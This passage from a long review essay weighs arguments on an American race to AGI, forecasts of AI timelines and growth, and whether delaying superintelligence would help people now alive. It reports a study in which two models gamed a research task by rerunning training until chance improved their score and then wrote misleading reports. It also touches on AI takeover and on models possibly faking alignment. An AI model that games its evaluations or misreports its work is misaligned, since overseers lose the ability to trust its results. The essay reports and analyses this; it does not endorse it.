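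China could compete, but it may not be trying to. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but argued that Americans should plan for the day it does. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, there is still time to influence whether China races, and an American crash programme might make it more likely to do so.

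### Would the time be used well?

A lead helps with safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and Aschenbrenner's own scenarios show how hard that would be. In one, officials with worrying test results are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen their model and started its own intelligence explosion. He admits he is not confident a government would handle this competently, but he argues that companies under commercial pressure would handle it worse.

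The extra time must also be enough for the alignment research. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on AI systems doing most of it, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The systems would have to produce arguments that people may be unable to evaluate. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so they may all make a mistake that a group of human researchers would be more likely to catch. If a thousand copies agree that the next system is safe, their agreement could be little better evidence than one copy's opinion. The weak results with reward models in Aschenbrenner's own experiment are another reason for doubt.

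*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* gives an objection from pessimists about alignment, that his plan does better if people can align superintelligence but only by giving up if they cannot. A two-year lead is valuable if alignment takes 18 months to solve, but if it takes 20 years, the leader reaches the danger first and has to stop anyway, with a rival two years behind.

### Is the race self-defeating?

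Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that China and Russia, if rational, would then have to regard an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. A limited attack, by hacking or with conventional weapons, could look less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't know what was at stake, if it could hide an enormous construction project, or if its rivals thought they could still win. In the last case, the race is close and the Americans have no safe lead to draw on.

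If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would be more dangerous, because it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would hold more power than democratic institutions could easily check. Aschenbrenner shares the worry about concentrated power, but he sees it as a reason to prefer government control to company control. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, Congress and the military chain of command more than any company's board.

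Whether restraint is possible depends on how much winning the race is worth. Suppose the United States values mutual restraint at 4, a race that both countries run at 1, and holding back while China races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, the United States should race whatever China does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would be hard to keep. Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might still lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Then the United States does best by making the same choice as China. With these invented numbers, it should hold back if China is more than 50% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and believe that it describes superintelligence. The remedy is to let each side check what the other is doing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also use a mathematical model to argue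 that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" and draws a comparison with nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. But an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be unstable, because the first country to break it could dominate the rest. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

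This is a good argument against an agreement that nobody can check. It is weaker against one with inspections, partly because he himself forecasts that the largest training cluster will use 100 gigawatts of electricity, which a country would have trouble hiding. But Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic when they say that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Companies now train their most advanced models for ordinary customers, and a country that had stolen an automated researcher could perhaps run it in existing data centres, with little for an inspector to see.

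Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any country that tries to get far ahead can expect its rivals to disable its project, for example by a cyberattack. Fear of this might keep every country from trying. According to Fortune (2025), they oppose a government push modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because it could backfire.

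Aschenbrenner had seen the danger of sabotage himself. He wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" at the start, because each country would have only a short time to stop a rival before the rival's lead became permanent. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in other countries' affairs if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He compared this to the bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for help with nuclear power.

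The timing of the offer is its weak point. Aschenbrenner wants to make it when it becomes clear that China is going to lose, which is when China would be most tempted to attack. China would also have to trust a promise from a country that, on his account, would soon be able to break it without consequences. An earlier offer would be more believable, but the United States would have to give up some of its advantage to make it.

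Aschenbrenner has a better reply to the charge that an American project would provoke China into racing. He expects the Chinese government to notice AGI anyway, once AI companies are worth trillions of dollars and software engineers start losing their jobs to AI. If so, American restraint would not prevent a race and might cause the United States to lose it. Rendall and colleagues see more danger in rivalry itself. They argue that nobody can count an AI's abilities the way they count missiles, so two countries might each believe they were ahead and go to war. This part of the dispute depends on how much of China's future effort would be a reaction to America's, which neither side can show.

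### From the essay to Washington

The essay reached influential people quickly. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, and Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought it was the document that "some general or national security person" would read and decide to act on.

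In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The recommendation clearly resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, and the timing is consistent with the essay having influenced it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a programme might work, links to the Commission's recommendation, a post by Ivanka Trump and the essay.

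That shows the same people were reading these documents, but not that one caused another. Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both published arguments in 2024 that democracies must stay ahead in AI. One governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly written down what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. The Commission could have got the idea from any of these people, or from the history of the atomic bomb.

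American policy has also followed only part of his advice. Katzke and Futerman found in December 2024 that the idea of a race to superintelligence had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, notes that the government loosened export controls on chips, although he had expected it to tighten security. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that he chose an unusual precedent, because most military technologies did not come from anything like the atomic bomb programme. Yet his language of winning and losing has become normal. In September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aaronson had warned that people who want speed at all costs would use the essay even if its author did not agree with them.

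The American and Chinese governments also began to talk about AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

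The talks came earlier than Aschenbrenner proposed, since he wanted to bargain only after an American victory was certain. A channel for incidents could lower the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. But none of the reported terms limits what either country may build or lets one inspect the other's data centres, so the talks have not yet really tested his prediction that a binding treaty would fail.

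## When do they expect AI to transform the economy, and how have their forecasts fared?

Aschenbrenner wants a race because he thinks AGI is close. In June 2024 he thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Ten months later, when Erdil and Besiroglu launched Mechanize, they gave an interview to Patel, who titled its first section "AGI will take another 3 decades". Yet Aschenbrenner was looking at much the same trends as Erdil and Besiroglu, who had measured one of them.

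### Counting powers of ten

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in powers of ten. A tenfold increase counts as one, a hundredfold as two and a threefold as about a half. Growth from different sources multiplies, so he can add the powers.

Developers had been roughly tripling the computing power used to train leading models each year. They had also been finding algorithms that needed less computing power to reach the same performance, and these gains were equivalent to roughly another tripling each year. Aschenbrenner's best data on algorithms came from a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu of nine years of progress in image recognition.

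Together the two trends add one power of ten a year, so the four years to the end of 2027 should add four, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's range is 3 to 6 powers of ten, with 2 to 3 from bigger computers and 1 to 3 from algorithms. His best guess is about 5, a factor of 100,000, which would cut a three-month training run to about a minute. That factor is ten times what the trends alone give, and to reach it developers would need something like the $100 billion computing cluster that he considered plausible but not certain, or unusually good luck with algorithms.

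The difference matters because he compares the total with the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he puts at 4.5 to 6 powers of ten. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that another step of that size could produce a model as good as an expert. Five powers of ten would repeat the step, but four would fall a little short. He admits that the comparison with children is flawed. It is the weakest part of his method, because no trend line shows how many powers of ten separate a smart student from a researcher.

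Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using its abilities. The models of 2024 could reason coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes, had no information about the company using them, and could barely operate a computer. He thought that fixing this would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues. He had some evidence that such fixes work, since better training and tools had raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of tasks for AI agents from 5% to nearly 40% without a new underlying model. He also guessed that letting a model think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes might help as much as about three powers of ten of extra training, if a pattern found in a board game held for language models. But he found unhobbling gains hard to put on the same scale as the others, so his total of about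 five powers of ten leaves out the changes he expected to make chatbots work like colleagues.

He saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of text to train on. He also thought that if AGI did not come within five to ten years, it might take much longer, because nobody can keep multiplying spending by ten once a cluster costs a trillion dollars, so he concentrated his forecast on the 2020s. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of further tenfold increases from one to ten, someone who expects five of them by the end of 2027 should give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

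### Counting dollars

Erdil and Barnett largely accept these inputs. They estimate that experimental computing power and software efficiency each grow three- to fourfold a year, which is also about half an order of magnitude. But in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil objects that nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can do most people's jobs. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, because customers pay for work that is useful to them, and he considers the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue the best single measure.

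He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and counts that work as automated once AI revenue reaches the same level. Nvidia's sales of AI chips came to about $100 billion in 2024, so they would have to double between seven and eight times to reach that level. If they kept doubling at the recent rate, that would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

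Erdil thought the truth lay between the two, with the growth rate falling by around 30% at each doubling. With that slowdown, seven doublings would take about 26 years if the first took one year. His median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

He got a similar date by comparing chips with brains. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used this approach in 1999 to predict human-level AI in 2029, according to Epoch AI. Erdil assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equalled only about four million brains in computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by the mid-2040s. But this approach assumes that AI will need about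 as much computation as a brain to do the same work, which is little more than a guess.

Barnett expected change much sooner than Erdil did. In an Epoch podcast from early 2025, Erdil's median forecast was that economic growth would exceed 5% a year for several years running in about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett had also won a bet on fast AI progress. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet him that no AI would get an A on Caplan's midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later. So the claim that automation was decades away describes Erdil's view better than that of Mechanize as a whole.

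### Why automated research might not be enough

Aschenbrenner expects that once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers will fit a decade of progress into a year or less. Erdil doubted this, arguing that a researcher's job is about as messy as other jobs, so AI won't be able to do it much earlier than other jobs. He also pointed out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that many of the best ideas work only in very large models, so a million new researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

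How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the "elasticity of substitution". If it is below one, a shortage of either input eventually limits progress, however much there is of the other. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett note that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and borrow a figure of 0.7 from a study of labour and machines in American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, the standard formula with this figure implies that even unlimited thinking, without more experiments, could speed research up only about fivefold. With an elasticity of one or more, there would be no such limit. Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong", and gave a 10% chance that AI progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months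 in the next decade without much growth in computing power.

Erdil and Barnett also think people overrate research as a source of wealth. They estimate that all public and private research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988, while more equipment per worker accounted for about half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The two therefore bet on automating ordinary jobs, and expected people to see large waves of automation before an explosion of science. One weakness of this argument is that the data come from an economy with human researchers, so they are little guide to what AI researchers could do if they thought much faster than any person.

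### How labour could become like capital

The same founders nevertheless expected extremely fast growth once AI could do nearly every job. The reason is easiest to see in a common textbook equation:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is productivity. The exponent 0.6 is Erdil and Barnett's figure for labour in the United States.

If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, its output rises by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32%, so returns on investment fall. But if AI can do what workers do, the country can also buy labour, in the form of chips and software. If it doubles both capital and labour, output doubles, so returns on investment don't fall.

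Suppose machines and AI workers worth $100 produce $50 of output a year, and their owners use $30 of it to buy more of them. The stock of machines and AI workers then grows by 30% a year, and so does output. That is about ten times the usual growth rate, a speed-up that Erdil and Besiroglu called plausible in their 2023 review. If people and machines also learn from practice as the economy grows, productivity (A) rises too and growth keeps accelerating.

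These forecasts depend on AI being able to do nearly everything. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many models in which AI can do every task predict growth of 20% a year or more. Some predict infinite output in a finite time, a sign that those models leave something out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, slow human tasks hold back the automated ones. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. Barnett himself was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would bring growth above 30%.

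### The forecasts at the end of 2026

AI has quickly improved at carrying out plans, the ability that Erdil thought would hold it back. In early 2025 he said that models knew a great deal but were bad at carrying out simple plans, and he saw no clear upward trend to extrapolate. One of his examples was Anthropic's Claude, which had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) then published the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Anthropic's new model and about 21% for the best models it was compared with.

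Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, and a freelance project with a written brief is easier to hand over than a whole job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models scored 65% on average. An employer may not be able to use work that meets only two-thirds of the requirements.

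Evidence on automated research is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called its progress "exceptionally fast". They tested only one invention, but newer models also failed to match it, even though they probably already knew the method.

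However, AI can speed up human researchers without replacing them, and there is evidence that it has. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

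If the estimate is roughly right, it counts against Erdil's view that AI progress would not accelerate much until AI had automated much of the economy, though it is still far below the tenfold acceleration he thought unlikely. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Erdil's bottleneck might not be visible yet, because Anthropic's computing power has been growing too.

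In mathematics, Aschenbrenner's confidence looks justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Erdil had admitted in early 2025 that he had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But he and Barnett had also argued that automating mathematics would not transform the economy, because mathematics is only one of many things technology depends on, and nothing since has refuted that argument.

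Revenue is the fairest test of Erdil's forecast because he chose that measure. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Over that year, Nvidia's annualised revenue grew by nearly $60 billion per quarter, three times the pace Erdil had measured. It would need to double between five and six more times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in 2032, the same year as in the extrapolation Erdil considered too fast.

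Revenue growth at AI companies has even accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The slowdown Erdil predicted hasn't come yet, but it still may, since his best example, the internet industry, doubled its revenue every year for a decade before growth collapsed.

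### A median that keeps moving

Erdil has shortened his forecasts in response to the evidence. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4. Erdil's figure was about 30 years in the podcast with Barnett and about 20 in his April 2025 essay. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his latest median for full automation as 2040. The wording of the question changed a little each time, but the implied date has moved from 2063 to 2055, then 2045, then 2040.

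In the podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction shouldn't make the whole revision at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. That answer was reasonable then, but it is harder to accept after two more revisions in the same direction.

His estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion has changed even more. In April 2025 he gave 10% for the next decade, or roughly 1% a year. In November 2026 he told Patel that it was "maybe" 10% to 20% likely in the next three years, or about 3% to 7% a year. Patel summarises his view as around a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo, who took the other side in the debate, gave more than 50%.

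Several of these forecasts are still open. Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027. Even then, "strikingly plausible" will be hard to score because he attached no probability to it, but he also wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", which can be scored. Erdil's forecast of a 30% chance of automating remote work within ten years runs until 2035. Nobody can test either man's account of explosive growth until AI can do most jobs. A few predictions from the debate will be easier to check. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and to control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

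### Why the date affects what people want

Speeding up AI looks more worthwhile to people who expect full automation to be far off. A company that made AI progress 10% faster would bring full automation almost three years sooner if it were 30 years away, but only about three months sooner if it were three years away. People who expect AI to take over jobs gradually may also worry less about speed, because governments and voters would have time to react to each wave of automation. Both points fit what Mechanize's founders believed in early 2025.

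If AGI is close and will lead to an intelligence explosion, speeding it up gains little time, and who builds it first matters more because a small lead could become decisive. Aschenbrenner's case for an American race to AGI depends on this reasoning.

Neither forecast settles whether AI should be sped up. Kokotajlo's timelines are even shorter than Aschenbrenner's were, but he wants AI companies to slow down substantially because he thinks people will probably lose control of AI otherwise. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty turns out to be necessary. Erdil's revisions to his forecast have also weakened one reason for hurrying. If full automation is 14 years away, a company that speeds progress up by 10% would bring it forward by about 15 months, less than half the gain under his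 earlier forecast of 30 years.

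## Would people alive today be better off if advanced AI came sooner?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI sooner mainly because it could save lives. About 78 million people die every 15 months at the current rate, so even a modest speed-up would do a great deal of good if advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths. He also counts among the benefits the wealth and new products that he and his co-founders promised when they launched Mechanize. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that delay would hardly lower the risk.

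Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, holds a milder version of this view. In 2025 he said that on balance he supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner, though he put the chance that AI would be bad for people overall at 15%. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz describes him as caring about safety and worrying mainly about concentrated power, but having a substantial motive to speed AI up.

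The promised wealth is less certain than it sounds. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They think most people would still become much richer, through investments, property and government payments. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of people alive today.

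### The break-even point

The medical argument is easier to put into numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose AI would end all these deaths on the day it arrived, unless it killed everyone instead. During a year's delay, 62 million people would die. Each percentage point by which the delay reduced the risk of extinction would save 82 million lives on average. So the delay would benefit people now alive, on balance, only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

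Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, and reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. By this arithmetic, the first delay would save 820 million lives and lose 62 million, while the second would save 82 million and lose about 620 million. (Barnett puts the deaths in a decade at nearly a billion, which seems too high.) Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a one-year delay that cuts the risk by one point. If the total risk is below 0.75%, a one-year delay would lose more lives than it saved, however good the safety research is.

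Charlie Guthmann, who commented on Barnett's essay, pointed out that a new drug takes at least seven years or so to win approval. He guessed that AGI in 2030 would not change medicine much until the early 2040s. If cures always come 12 years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year, and a year's worth of people still miss them. The lag means that many of those people are now about 60 instead of 75.

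The number of deaths AI would prevent matters more. If it prevented only half, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. Delay would also do less harm if ordinary research and industry kept improving in the meantime, because the cures might then be delayed by less than a year.

The simple count also gives every death the same weight. This is reasonable if AI reverses ageing, because an 80-year-old who just missed the cure would lose about as many years of life as a child. But suppose AI only cured diseases and each person it saved lived another ten years, while the average person would lose 50 years to extinction. A year's delay would then mean 620 million lost years of life, and each percentage point of extinction risk would mean an expected loss of 4.1 billion, so the delay would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.15 points. Much of the case for hurrying therefore depends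 on AI reversing ageing, which is harder than curing any one disease.

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk falls. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the first year removes 2 points, the fifth about 0.8 and the sixth less than 0.7. The best choice is to wait five years. If the risk starts at 2%, the same research removes only 0.4 points in the first year, and it is better not to wait. Two people who agree about ethics and safety research can therefore still disagree about a pause if one thinks AI is five times as dangerous as the other does.

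### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has analysed this choice from two moral starting points. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the total view, on which the best outcome has the most total well-being, counting all future beings. A civilisation that spread through space could support a vast number of happy people, so each year of delay would lose a huge amount of well-being, but extinction would lose all of it. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth, so that reduction would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed.

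Even on the total view, waiting is worthwhile only up to a point, because other catastrophes could happen first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent of AI risk. He also found that selfish actors who wanted to survive should accept more risk than that.

In 2026 Bostrom took a person-affecting view, judging outcomes only by how good or bad they are for particular people, in this case those alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. This was less of a reversal than it may seem, since *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already noted that this perspective "favors speed".

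His first model offers a choice between superintelligence now and never. Without it, people now alive will live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

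Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's second model allows people to wait while AI becomes safer. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or at once, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105, and launching at once is best only if the risk is below about 19%. So the option of waiting brings the limit down from 97% to 19%.

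The answer also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom sets this rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year, because people who died at that constant rate would live another 40 years on average. But real death rates rise with age, and only about 0.75% of people will die this year. His model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay more than threefold. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months with a death rate of 2.5%, and about 11 years with a rate of 0.75%. The right figure is probably a little under 11 years, but still around a decade, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

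Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people care less about distant years, they should generally wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better. Aversion to risk favours waiting, and he notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. These changes usually don't lead to very long delays in his model, though he uses the high death rate for all of them.

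His most practical result is that a pause of months or a few years would often improve safety more if it came once AGI exists than if it came earlier. Before then, safety researchers can study only AGI's weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the real system and use its help, so he expects a burst of rapid progress that slows as they solve the easier problems. Developers could also use the results of safety tests to decide when to launch. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development to reach this stage sooner, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

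### People who are not yet alive

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting view, on which only existing people matter. He thought it might be one part of a more complex and plausible view. A critic replied that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a calculation that leaves out that concern misrepresents even their own wishes. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on future generations than on the present one, and often leave them large debts. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

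The critic is right about that, and giving future people even moderate weight makes a large difference. About 130 million babies are born each year. If everyone born in the next hundred years counts as much as a person alive now, the loss from extinction rises from 8.2 billion lives to about 21 billion, and the break-even point falls from 0.75 points to about 0.3. People who care about their future grandchildren could accept this calculation without having a view on space colonisation.

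Barnett replies to the total view. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would reject arguments about housing or war that relied on such predictions. He adds that AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, so human extinction caused by AI need not leave the universe empty. He also suspects that preventing an AI takeover now would only postpone the loss of human control. In a comment on Barnett's essay, David Denkenberger responds that this last argument works only if humans are nearly certain to lose control eventually. He argues that even a 1% chance of humans keeping control for good would make the stakes astronomical, if their future would be much better than one run by AI.

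Barnett's scepticism about the distant future is reasonable, but it does not apply to the next century. Extinction would prevent the births of people who would otherwise be born in 2050, and knowing this does not require a billion-year forecast.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

A patient normally consents to surgery, but Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that Bostrom's comparison to surgery gives the decision to a social planner and leaves out the patient's own preferences. People may want their children to outlive them, or want to live in a world they can understand, and a count of healthy years does not include these wishes.

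The answer also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay benefits that person if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about 5 points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that if society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, it should launch advanced AI earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

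Some people with a good deal to gain from cures still think faster AI isn't worth the risk. Häggström was 58 when he wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he found accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post on the same trade-off, had thought about it while his wife was dying. He still believed that caution was better on balance, even if people like her would not benefit.

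The best reply is that waiting is also risky, and the people who would die during a pause have not consented to it either. Barnett adds that a pause requires coercion, and he prefers a presumption of liberty to one of caution. But freedom to innovate does not usually include freedom to expose bystanders to a serious risk of death. Since neither course has everyone's consent, the consent objection supports letting the public decide through governments more than it supports any particular date for advanced AI.

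There may be outcomes worse than death. Some of Bostrom's critics fear that a few people could use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better, though people might still impose it out of cruelty. Bostrom's calculations leave out such outcomes, and including them would weaken the case for haste. He notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction could be well below the chance of misalignment.

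### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Barnett argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is following the same path, since newer models more reliably do what users want, and he sees no evidence that they are only pretending to be aligned. On this view, a pause would interrupt the process that makes AI safe.

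But investigators can study a plane crash because it leaves most of humanity unharmed. If Yudkowsky is right that people must succeed with superintelligence on the first critical try, they could not fix the next version after a failure. Experience with weaker models helps only if it carries over to much stronger ones. A commenter called titotal also argued that if society learns by living with a technology, very fast progress gives it less time to learn. Barnett's examples therefore support continued deployment better than they support acceleration.

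Bostrom thinks delay can be productive but warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he observes that companies now lead by only a few months.

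This is a problem for anyone who cites his paper to support acceleration. Moving fast towards AGI is a good plan only if somebody can stop at the end, which requires either a comfortable lead or an agreement among rivals. A company like Mechanize, which set out to supply all the leading developers, could bring AGI closer without giving any of them a longer lead.

### Could narrower AI bring the cures?

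People might get many of the medical benefits without building AGI. Guy Raveh, another commenter on Barnett's essay, suggested speeding up work on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down work on general language models.

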